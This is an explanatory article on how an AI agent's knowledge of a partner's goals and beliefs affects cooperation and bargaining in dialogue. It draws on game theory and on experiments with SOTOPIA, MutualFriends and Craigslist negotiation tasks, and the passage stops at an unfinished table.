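# Information asymmetry in dialogue between agents: when knowing a partner's goals and beliefs helps in cooperation and in bargaining

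## What is hidden between two agents in a dialogue, and how success is scored

Information asymmetry occurs when one party to an interaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in markets and bargaining. More recently, computer scientists have studied it in conversations between language models. These models now often work as agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, sometimes on a person's behalf and against another person's agent. When two agents talk, neither can usually see what the other wants, knows or would accept. How much this information would help depends a good deal on what the two are trying to do.

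In the game MutualFriends, two strangers each have a private list of friends and chat to find the one person who appears on both lists. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) created the game for *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* and paid online workers to play it. Each list held 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer. In one dialogue, a player mentions that most of their friends work for Google, the partner asks about Columbia University, and a few messages later both select Jessica, who matches both details. About 9,000 of the 11,000 pairs succeeded within the five minutes allowed, and most of the others failed because someone left early.

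Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over a price, and each has a private limit. The buyer wants to know the lowest price the seller would accept, and has good reason to hide the highest price they would pay. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents 6,682 similar conversations about goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist. In one, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275. The buyer offers $150, the seller counters with $245, and they settle on $225 with free delivery. That is $33 more than the buyer's private target of $192. A target is less strict than a limit, which a sensible buyer would walk away rather than exceed.

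Both pairs lack information about each other, but only the strangers can safely fix that by telling each other everything.

### What one agent may not know about the other

In the friends game, each player knows exactly what the other wants, and only their knowledge is hidden. In the haggling scene, the broad goal is also obvious (buyers like low prices), but the price limit is secret. Preferences can be hidden too. A recruiter and a job candidate, for example, may each be unsure whether the other cares more about salary or the starting date. Softer facts about a partner's situation can also be hidden. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives its simulated bargaining partner a hidden price limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

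What each side believes about the other can also be hidden. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats recursive beliefs, meaning beliefs about other agents' beliefs, as a separate topic alongside understanding preferences and behaviour. A seller who has learned the buyer's limit can pretend not to know it, but this only works while the buyer is unaware that the seller knows.

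### Access, inference and use

An agent can learn its partner's private state in two ways. It can have access, meaning someone tells it the partner's goals, knowledge or limits directly. Or it can infer them from the conversation to build a partner model, which is its estimate of what the partner wants, knows and will accept. Inferring them takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to reason from them. Either way, the agent still has to use what it has learned sensibly.

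An agent can predict its partner correctly and still fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found this in a very simple case. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time, but scored 0.86 points per round below the best possible play. Random moves would have scored 1.0 below, and the best replies to its own predictions only 0.12 below. These are old models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Riemer and colleagues' distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting the partner) and functional theory of mind (adapting to the partner) is still useful. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)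 discusses the same problem under the term "knowing-doing gap".

Zhang and colleagues found a way to put numbers on the steps. Because they wrote the rules of the simulated partner themselves, they could compute a close approximation to the best possible play against it. They then ran each agent under three conditions: with only the conversation to go on, with the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden traits given everything said so far, and with the traits themselves. The agent's total shortfall splits into three parts:

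- inference: the gain from replacing the agent's own guesses with the correct probabilities;
- uncertainty: the further gain from replacing the probabilities with the truth;
- use (they call it control): whatever shortfall remains when nothing about the partner's traits is hidden any more.

For GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 98% of the shortfall remained after it was told the truth about its partner. For Claude Opus 4.7, a far stronger model, the correct probabilities closed 1% of the shortfall, while the truth closed slightly more than all of it, which is possible because the computed best play is only approximate. So if an experimenter gives an agent information about its partner and sees no improvement, that result alone doesn't show the information was useless, because the agent may have been unable to use it.

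### Who knows what: the conditions an experimenter can set up

With two agents, A and B, there are four basic arrangements.

| Condition | A sees | B sees | Version with language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side informed | own state | own state | private-goal simulation: two model instances take turns |
| One side informed | both states | own state | as above, but one instance has access |
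| Both sides informed | both states | both states | mutual-access simulation: two instances take turns |
| Single author | – | – | single-author simulation: one model sees everything and writes both parts |

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested the first three conditions on the same haggling task, running the one-sided condition once with an informed buyer and once with an informed seller. The single-author condition comes from work on generating dialogues, and *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the private-goal and mutual-access conditions. It differs from them in kind, not just in how much access it gives, because a single author writes both parts and determines whether the seller gives in, so there is no second agent who could refuse.

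"Uninformed" agents usually know something about their partner. In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agents knew the range from which the computer had drawn their partner's limit, and that every value in it was equally likely. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested an intermediate level of access they call coarse. In haggling, agents at this level learn that a price acceptable to both exists, but not what it is.

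Much of the work on private goals uses *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a role-play environment for language models built from 90 social scenarios and 40 invented characters. Two agents each play a character for up to 20 turns. Both see the shared scene, such as an antique chair for sale on a patio at $100, but each sees only its own goal. How much they see of each other's profiles depends on how the characters are related. Strangers see nothing, acquaintances see a few public facts such as occupation, and friends, relatives and partners see everything except secrets. SOTOPIA has become a standard test, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists three earlier papers that relied only on it and its hard subset.

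### Shared and opposed interests

MutualFriends is a common-interest task, so both agents succeed or both fail. In a purely competitive task, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Mixed tasks fall between these extremes because some outcomes are better for both sides than others, but the sides disagree about which of those to choose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed.

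Researchers usually classify haggling as competition, but it is also partly cooperative, because the buyer and seller compete over the price while sharing an interest in reaching a deal. He et al. scored their Craigslist deals as a zero-sum game in which both sides get zero if the price is halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target. The television deal gave the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about -0.2. When He et al. trained agents on this score, however, both sides lost a full point if they failed to agree.

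In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller has a kilogram of rice that would fetch $1.00 on the open market, where a buyer could get the same rice for $2.00. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, the total gain possible from a deal. If they trade at a price *p*, the buyer gains 2 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 1. At $1.80, the buyer gains 20 cents and the seller gains 80 cents.

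The joint value of an outcome is the sum of both parties' gains. Here it is $1.00 at every price, because *p* cancels out, and zero without a deal. Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient when no change could make one party better off without harming the other. Every price from $1.00 to $2.00 qualifies, since each extra cent for the seller is a cent less for the buyer. So efficiency rules out walking away from the rice but doesn't determine the price.

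The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, in this case (2 − *p*)(*p* − 1). The product is 0.16 at $1.80 and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is $1.50, the equal split. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions together: it treats identical bargainers alike, it leaves no possible gain unclaimed, it gives the same answer whatever units each side's gains are measured in, and its answer doesn't change when someone removes options the parties would not have chosen. The solution is a standard of comparison, and real bargainers may agree on deals far from it, especially when they can't see each other's limits.

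### Five ways to keep score

A common-interest task is easy to score because task success is a yes or no, such as whether both players selected the same friend. Bargaining needs more measures. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The share of surplus is one side's gain divided by the whole surplus, so at $1.80 the rice buyer gets 20%. Joint value is the sum of both sides' gains. The fifth measure, SOTOPIA's goal completion score, rates how far a character reached its goal from 0 to 10. The rating usually comes from another language model acting as judge, whose reliability is a separate problem.

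The deal rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it can miss large differences in how the surplus is divided. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recorded deals in at least 97% of negotiations for every model and every information condition. Yet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 32% to 70%, depending on which side knew the other's limit. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of possible deals, more than any other model, and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer and captured 69%.

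A high deal rate can even be a bad sign, because some negotiations should end without a deal. If the rice buyer could pay at most $0.80, for example, no price would suit both sides. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a third of their test negotiations this way to expose agents that agree too readily. They also found that training small models on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. A later round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the deal rate again but reduced their share.

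Including failed negotiations in the average can change which agents score higher. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents whose instructions people had written. In negotiations over several issues, agents with warm, friendly instructions averaged more points than cold ones when failed negotiations were included, because they reached deals more often, but fewer points when only completed deals were counted.

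Joint value doesn't distinguish between deals over rice, where any deal yields the same total, but it becomes informative when there are several things to trade. Erdogan and colleagues give an example with two goods, in which each agent holds more of the good that its partner prefers. When the agents knew only how the other ranked the goods, they swapped two units for two and reached the largest possible total. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent gave one unit and took two. This increased its own gain but reduced the total to 75% of the maximum, because it kept a unit that its partner would have valued more. Whether the extra information helped therefore depends on whether success is scored by that agent's gain or by joint value.

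In haggling, joint value is the same whether the price is fair or lopsided, so Erdogan and colleagues use Nash's product, rescaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. Rice sold at $1.80 scores 0.64. Rice sold at $2.00 creates a dollar of value but scores 0, the same as no deal, because all of that value goes to the seller.

The goal completion score depends on how the scenario's author worded the goals. In SOTOPIA's chair scenario, the buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. No price meets both goals as written. Because they are targets, not limits, we can't tell from them whether a sale at $85 would leave either side better off than no sale. A judge can still rate the outcome for each character, but a rise in the average rating could come from better bargaining or just from characters giving up their targets more readily to close the sale.

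## What theory says about the value of knowing the other side

Free information never makes an ideal decision maker who acts alone worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. A hiker who hears a weather forecast can still pack as if they hadn't heard it. This reasoning holds for only some pairs of agents, mainly because a partner may react to what an agent knows.

### A lone decision maker and a well-coordinated team

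In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) studied how to compare sources of information. The comparison relies on garbling, which means adding noise to a source's reports without looking at the truth. For example, if a rain forecast is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, reversing one report in four at random produces a forecast that is right 70% of the time. The 70% forecast is therefore a garbled version of the 90% one, and nobody has a reason to prefer it.

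*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) states Blackwell's theorem for finite cases: one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. Many sources can't be ranked this way, since a rain forecast, for example, is better for some decisions and a wind forecast for others.

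Two agents with a common goal are in the same position as a lone decision maker if they coordinate perfectly. They can agree beforehand how to use whatever either of them learns, and they can agree to ignore some of it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves a version of Blackwell's theorem for teams, in which adding noise to each member's information produces a worse arrangement. In the friends game, seeing the partner's list may help a pair that plays well and cannot hurt it.

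Perfect coordination is a strong assumption, though. Suppose two friends want to meet and know of only one café, so they both go there. If both then hear of a second café that is just as good, and each picks one at random, they miss each other half the time. They could still have met every time by sticking to the first café, so the new information hurt them only because they didn't coordinate their choices.

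*Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) studies people who share a problem and learn from one another but don't work as a team. It finds that a source of information that is better in Blackwell's sense is not always better for the group. For instance, someone who copies an earlier choice doesn't reveal their own information to those who come later.

### When a partner reacts to what an agent knows

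Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game in which information makes both players poorer. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither player knows the colour, the second does best to name the opposite colour from the first, and each wins $6 half the time. When both know it, both name the true colour and get $2. The total falls from $6 to $4. Working through the same rules for the other cases gives the following average payoffs:

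| Who knows the colour | First player gets | Second player gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, and the second is aware of this | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, in secret | $6 | $0 |
| Only the second | $1 | $4 |

The first player would pay to avoid being openly informed, because the second player would then copy their guess. But knowing the colour in secret is worth $3 more than not knowing it, so the harm comes from the second player knowing that the first is informed.

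In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) proved that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The usual examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games, while Neyman put the situations with and without the extra information inside one larger game. The result doesn't make open access safe, because telling an agent something in front of its partner also changes what the partner knows.

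In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, information can't hurt the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows they have it. Each player can guarantee themselves some payoff however the opponent plays. New information adds strategies and removes none, so this guaranteed payoff can't fall. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that each player does at least as well when they know more.

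Most bargaining lies between perfect teamwork and pure conflict. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999), in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, found a condition under which more information doesn't hurt any player there either. If one outcome is best for every player when they have the better information, no equilibrium with less information gives any player more than that outcome does. *Positive value of information in games* adds that this outcome is an equilibrium. It also proves that, conversely, whenever the players would disagree about which efficient outcome is best, there is a game with those possible payoffs in which less information leaves some player better off.

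The friends game and the café problem both meet the condition. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that two particular people will find it. Like haggling, the card game fails the condition, because its players would disagree about how to split the $6.

There is also no general ranking of kinds of information once interests differ. Borm (1988) studied two-player conflicts in which one side learns something about a chance event, and found that almost any ranking can occur, both for the side that learns and for the side that doesn't. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, analysed a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. By choosing what to tell each player, the maven can determine which outcomes become the only equilibrium. An experimenter who gives one agent access to another's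 goals has much the same power.

### A seller who makes one offer

A price-bargaining example shows more concretely who gains. Suppose a seller makes a buyer one final offer for an item that is worth nothing to the seller. The item's value to the buyer, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer accepts any price up to *v*.

A seller who doesn't know *v* and asks a price *p* sells with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.5. At that price, the buyer gains *v* − 0.5 whenever *v* is above 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.125. Full trade would have produced an expected joint gain of 0.5. The missing 0.125 is lost from sales that don't happen because the buyer's value is below the asking price.

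A seller who knows *v* asks for *v* or slightly less, and always makes the sale. The seller now gets the whole 0.5 and the buyer gets nothing. Joint value has risen from 0.375 to 0.5, so by that measure access helped. But only half of the seller's extra 0.25 comes from sales that would otherwise have been lost, and the other half comes from the buyer.

The result depends heavily on who makes the final offer. If the buyer makes it and knows that the seller's cost is zero, the buyer offers next to nothing and the seller accepts, because a small payment is better than no sale. The seller then gains nothing from knowing *v*. Knowing a partner's limit helps an agent only if it can ask for better terms and credibly refuse to settle for less.

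Partial access can have quite different effects from full access. If the seller learns only whether *v* is above or below 0.5, the best price for a high-value buyer is still 0.5, and every such buyer accepts. For a low-value buyer the best price drops to 0.25, and half of them accept. The seller's average gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, and the buyer's rises from 0.125 to about 0.16 because the seller no longer charges low-value buyers the price that suits high-value ones.

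Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out all the ways the gains from trade can be divided when the seller has such partial information. Depending on what the seller learns, any division is possible in which the buyer gets at least zero, the seller gets at least as much as with no information, and the two together get no more than full trade would produce. In this example the buyer could get anything from zero to 0.25, which is twice what they get from an uninformed seller. The effect on the buyer depends on which buyers the seller can tell apart, not just on whether the seller knows more.

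### When both limits are hidden

In ordinary haggling, both sides have something to hide. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Let *s* be the seller's reservation price and *b* the buyer's, and let each be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other. One equilibrium has simple linear strategies:

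- the seller asks for (2/3)*s* + 1/4;
- the buyer offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12.

A slightly higher offer would win the buyer a few more deals, each worth the difference between the buyer's value and the price offered. The buyer shades their offer because a higher one would also raise the price of every deal they were going to make anyway, by half of the increase. The best offer balances these two effects. If the seller's asking prices are spread evenly upwards from 1/4, as they are here, the best offer is (2/3)*b* + 1/12. The seller faces the same trade-off in reverse.

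Sometimes both sides shade their prices so much that they miss a good deal. If the seller's limit is 0.40 and the buyer's is 0.60, any price between the two would suit both. But the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade.

Under these two strategies, a trade happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If *d* is the difference between the limits, the expected joint gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141. If both sides knew both limits and always traded when they could, the integral would start at zero and come to 1/6, or about 0.167. Hidden limits therefore prevent about 44% of the possible deals but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

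Full information doesn't guarantee the 1/6. Two people who know each other's limits can still disagree over the price, and in some equilibria under the sealed-price rules, both name prices the other can't accept and never trade.

### Why a better procedure doesn't recover every deal

It might seem that a mediator, or just a longer conversation, could recover the missing deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can recover them all under the following conditions:

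- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible item, with payment in money.
- Each knows their own value for the item but sees the other's as an independent random draw from a known range, in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure the buyer values the item more.
- Both are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, and money matters to them in the same way whether or not they have the item.
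- Both take part voluntarily, so each must expect to gain at least zero, given their own value.
- Nobody outside the bargain contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

They used the revelation principle to cover every possible bargaining procedure, including open-ended talk. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could privately ask each side for its true value, then carry out the strategy that side would have used with the value it reports. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original bargaining, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So they only needed to check procedures in which both sides report honestly.

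Getting a buyer and a seller to report their values honestly can cost the entire gain from trade. One way to do it is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither report then affects the reporter's own price, so neither side has a reason to lie. But each side collects the full gain from trade, so someone else has to supply the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, this subsidy averages 1/6, which is the entire gain available. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would work.

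They also showed that, in this evenly spread case, the best any procedure can do without a subsidy is to trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed prices already achieve that. So rational bargainers can't get more than 9/64, however well they talk, unless they have information they can't fake, such as direct access to each other's limits.

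An experiment can easily break some of the theorem's conditions. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 produces a deal every time without anyone revealing anything. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. An experiment that draws limits from a few widely spaced values could therefore produce perfect efficiency without contradicting the theorem.

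In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia question the assumption about money. They show that efficient trade is possible if the bargainers dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on how much they value the item, and they argue that realistic levels can be enough. The theorem is still a good guide to agents that experimenters reward in plain points or dollars.

When bargaining takes time, the loss can also come from delay. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) describes an equilibrium in which bargainers who expect larger gains settle sooner, while those with less to gain hold out. The losses grow as each side becomes less certain about what the other wants.

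### When public information destroys value

Informing the seller in the one-offer example hurt the buyer but raised joint value, while informing both players in the card game left both poorer. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a public announcement can similarly harm people who dislike risk if it comes before they can trade.

Suppose one of two people will soon have 100 and the other will have nothing, with equal chances. Each person's utility is the square root of their wealth, so both dislike risk. If they agree now to share equally, each is certain to have 50, which gives a utility of about 7.07. If, before they agree, someone announces who will get the money, the lucky one has no reason to share. One then has a utility of 10 and the other zero, so before the announcement each has an expected utility of only 5, the same as having 25 for certain.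 Each would therefore give up as much as 25 of their 50 to prevent the announcement.

In Hirshleifer's example, corn traders don't yet know whether the harvest will be good or bad. If one trader secretly learns which it will be, they can sell claims that will soon be worthless at current prices, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices adjust, all the traders consume what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Public information helps when traders can still change what they plant, because then it affects how much corn there will be.

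The same distinction applies to an agent's knowledge of its partner. This knowledge can add joint value when it leads to a deal that would otherwise have failed, or to a better swap of goods. If it only changes the price of a deal that would have happened anyway, it moves money from one side to the other.

### How much honest talk can convey

Agents with no direct access to each other's goals and beliefs can still learn about them through conversation. How much they can learn depends on how far their interests agree, even if both express themselves perfectly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message is free to send and the receiver can't check it, so economists call this cheap talk.

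*Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) presents a standard model in which a sender knows a number θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to θ, but the sender wants the action to be a little higher, at θ + *b*, where the bias *b* measures the conflict between them. If the receiver believed every exact report, a sender who saw 0.30 with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.40. The receiver would learn to distrust exact reports, so full honesty can't last.

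Vague reports can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the middle of each interval. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the two reports, because their ideal action of 0.4 is equally far from both responses. A sender who sees a lower value prefers to report "below", because exaggerating would push the action too high.

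Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. In this example, a bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing. When interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium leaves both players as well off as they would be if the messages were meaningless.

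Haggling is close to this extreme, because a buyer wants a lower price whatever the item is worth to them. If saying "I can only pay $1.20" reliably lowered the price, every buyer would say it. Talk can still help where the buyer's and seller's interests overlap, such as in finding out which features each cares about most. In a common-interest task, the bias is zero and complete honesty is an equilibrium. Direct access to a partner's goals and beliefs therefore adds most when the two have reason to mislead each other, and least when they want the same thing and communicate well.

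### Ignorance and weakness as commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose the rice buyer from the earlier example, who could pay up to $2.00, signs a binding contract to give a third party $5 if the price exceeds $1.10. A seller who sees the contract, and whose limit is $1.00, should accept $1.10 rather than lose the sale. An employee whose boss has forbidden them to pay more than $1.10 can get the same price, even though they have less authority than the boss.

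This works only if the seller knows about the contract. A seller who hadn't heard of it might hold out for $1.50, and both would lose the deal. By the same logic, an agent that can't receive a threat has nothing to fear from it, since making the threat would be pointless. Knowing a partner's constraints can therefore be a disadvantage, because the partner can use them as leverage.

Ignorance of one's own situation can have a similar effect. In the example of the seller who makes one offer, suppose the buyer knows only whether the item is worth more or less than 0.62 to them, and the seller knows that the buyer's information is limited in this way. On average, the item is worth 0.31 to the buyer in the low case and 0.81 in the high case. The seller does slightly better by asking for 0.31, which always produces a sale, than by asking for 0.81 and selling 38% of the time. The buyer then gains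 0.19 on average, compared with 0.125 for a buyer who knows the exact value. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) identifies the best possible information for a buyer in this position, and with that information every worthwhile trade goes ahead.

However, ignorance helps a bargainer only while the other side can rely on it, so the buyer has to resist learning more. Once the seller has asked for 0.31, a buyer in the low case would like to check whether the item is worth that much. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies buyers who can pay to learn in private. As the cost of learning falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium that is worst for both sides among those possible when learning is free.

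### Predictions for experiments

These results assume that agents reason correctly and expect their partners to do the same. Language models sometimes don't, as in the rock-paper-scissors games, but the predictions are still specific enough to test.

In a common-interest task, giving both agents access to each other's goals and beliefs shouldn't lower their success rate. If it does, the likely causes are poor coordination or poor use of the information. An experimenter can separate the two by giving the pair a fixed rule for choosing between equally good options. Access should help less when the agents have plenty of time to talk, since neither has a reason to lie.

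In haggling, if only one agent knows its partner's limit, that agent should get a larger share of the surplus, particularly if it makes the final offer. Some language models depart from this prediction. Informing both sides should mainly help them close deals with a small surplus that would otherwise fail. When limits are spread evenly over the same range, this can raise joint value by at most about 19% over the best uninformed bargaining, from 9/64 to 1/6. If uninformed agents already close nearly every possible deal, knowing the limits can change little except the price.

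The effect of having access to a partner's goals and beliefs can also depend on whether the partner knows about that access. An agent with secret access should do at least as well as it would without access, provided it uses the information sensibly. If the partner knows, this guarantee holds only in zero-sum games, and in other games the agent may do worse than if it had learned nothing. If an experimenter gives one agent access without controlling what the other believes about it, they can't tell which case the results reflect.

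## The experiment that compared private, shared and single-author conversations

By 2024, many researchers had simulated conversations by having one language model write both parts, and they didn't always say so. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known simulated town, published by Park and colleagues in 2023, to learn that its initial version used this method. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study, *Is this the real life?*, tested whether this shortcut makes models look more socially capable than they are. It also tested two separate agents that could see each other's goals, which directly measures how much that knowledge helps.

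The experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Newer models surpassed both long ago, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, but researchers still use the same scenarios and much of the same prompt.

### What each model could see

The study used SOTOPIA's 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues chose five pairs of characters for each scenario, which gave 450 dialogues per model in each mode. GPT-4 then judged goal completion.

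In the scenario whose prompts they published, two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, want to find out whether they have a friend in common. Donovan knows Chris, Chester, Wendell, Demetrius and Jacob. Benjamin knows Joseph, Lillian, Vivian, Murray and Jacob. Each friend has a hobby and an employer, and both players have instructions not to simply list the names. The three modes differ as follows:

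- In the private-goal simulation, the model playing Donovan sees his list of friends, but only the word "Unknown" in place of Benjamin's goal. A second instance plays Benjamin in the same way.
- In the mutual-access simulation, each instance also sees the other's goal and list. It can find Jacob by comparing the lists before anyone speaks.
- In the single-author simulation, one model sees everything and writes the whole script of up to 20 turns in one go.

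The published private-goal prompt hides Benjamin's friends but reveals his background and his secret, that he comes from a rich oil family. SOTOPIA's rules hide both from strangers. If the runs used the same prompt, the private-goal and mutual-access modes differed only in whether the agents could see each other's goals and the knowledge listed with them. Revealing the secret would matter little in this scenario, since knowing about the family's wealth does not help in finding Jacob.

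### How much access helped

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the experiment with characters who had names but no background, personality or secrets. The average goal completion scores were:

| Model and characters | Private goals | Mutual access | Single author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, full profiles | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 6.94 | 7.64 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral, full profiles | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
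| Mixtral, names only | 7.34 | 8.03 | 8.48 |

Mutual access raised the score by 0.50 to 0.81 points in every row. The gain was about as large when the characters had no secrets to reveal, so it must have come mostly from seeing the partner's goal.

With full profiles, letting the agents see each other's goals closed 89% of the gap between private-goal and single-author conversations for Mixtral, but only 34% for GPT-3.5. So for GPT-3.5, most of the single author's advantage came from something other than the agents' knowledge of each other's goals.

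These averages mix very different situations, so Zhou and colleagues looked separately at one cooperative task and one competitive one. In the cooperative task, adapted from MutualFriends, the agents had to find a mutual friend. GPT-3.5 scored 5.86 with private goals and 9.78 as a single author. Agents with mutual access did about as well as the single author and far better than agents with private goals.

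In the competitive task, haggling over goods from Craigslist, GPT-3.5 scored 2.73 with private goals and 7.75 as a single author. Agents that could see each other's goals still scored well below the single author. The differences in both patterns were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but each scenario had only five dialogues per mode, so the scores for a single task are based on far fewer than 450 dialogues.

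As expected, access helped the strangers, because the partner's list contains the answer. But two ideal agents would have found Jacob without access, since neither stranger has any reason to lie and 20 turns is plenty of time to discuss five friends each. The low private-goal score therefore reflects weak communication as well as missing information.

The rule against listing names may also have contributed. In a private-goal dialogue that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, Benjamin asks in a single message whether Donovan knows Joseph, Lillian, Vivian, Murray or Jacob, and Donovan recognises Jacob. Asking this way is sensible but close to what the instructions ruled out. Access may therefore have helped partly by letting agents find the friend without breaking the rule.

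### How the single author succeeded

Zhou and colleagues measured how early in each friend-finding dialogue someone first named the shared friend, on a scale where 0 is the start and 1 is the end. The average was 0.13 for single-author dialogues and 0.39 for private-goal ones. In one single-author dialogue, Donovan asks after some small talk whether Benjamin knows Jacob, and Benjamin replies that Jacob is a good friend.

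A real Donovan, choosing from five names at random, would have a one-in-five chance of starting with Jacob and would reach him on the third try on average. The single author gets it right immediately because it has both lists. Zhou and colleagues call this information leakage, since a character acts on information that only the author has. The mutual-access agents also tended to name the friend early, but their characters had the information themselves.

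The position of the first mention is a rough measure, because a person can name a friend before discovering that the other person knows them. Benjamin, for instance, names Jacob while listing all five of his friends, before he has learned anything about Donovan's list.

In the haggling task, the main difference was how often the characters reached a deal. They reached one in 94% of single-author dialogues but only 30% of private-goal ones, where agents tended to walk away once a deal looked unlikely.

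A scenario about a road trip shows how a single author can smooth over a conflict. Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. In the single-author version, Naomi yawns, and Lena notices and suggests that they stop somewhere for a while. This version is pleasant to read, but Lena never agrees to drive. In both versions with separate agents, the women exchange long, polite messages and keep returning to the same disagreement.

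### Training agents on single-author dialogues

Because single-author dialogues are so successful, agents might be able to learn from them. Zhou and colleagues wrote 269 new scenarios, including some about bargaining and finding mutual friends, and had GPT-3.5 write both sides of a dialogue for five pairs of characters in each scenario. After they removed incomplete dialogues, 1,252 remained.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these dialogues, training it further to produce the next line from only the speaking character's goal and the conversation so far. The model would be given the same information when playing that character in a private-goal simulation.

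| GPT-3.5 | Private goals | Private goals, after fine-tuning | Single author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
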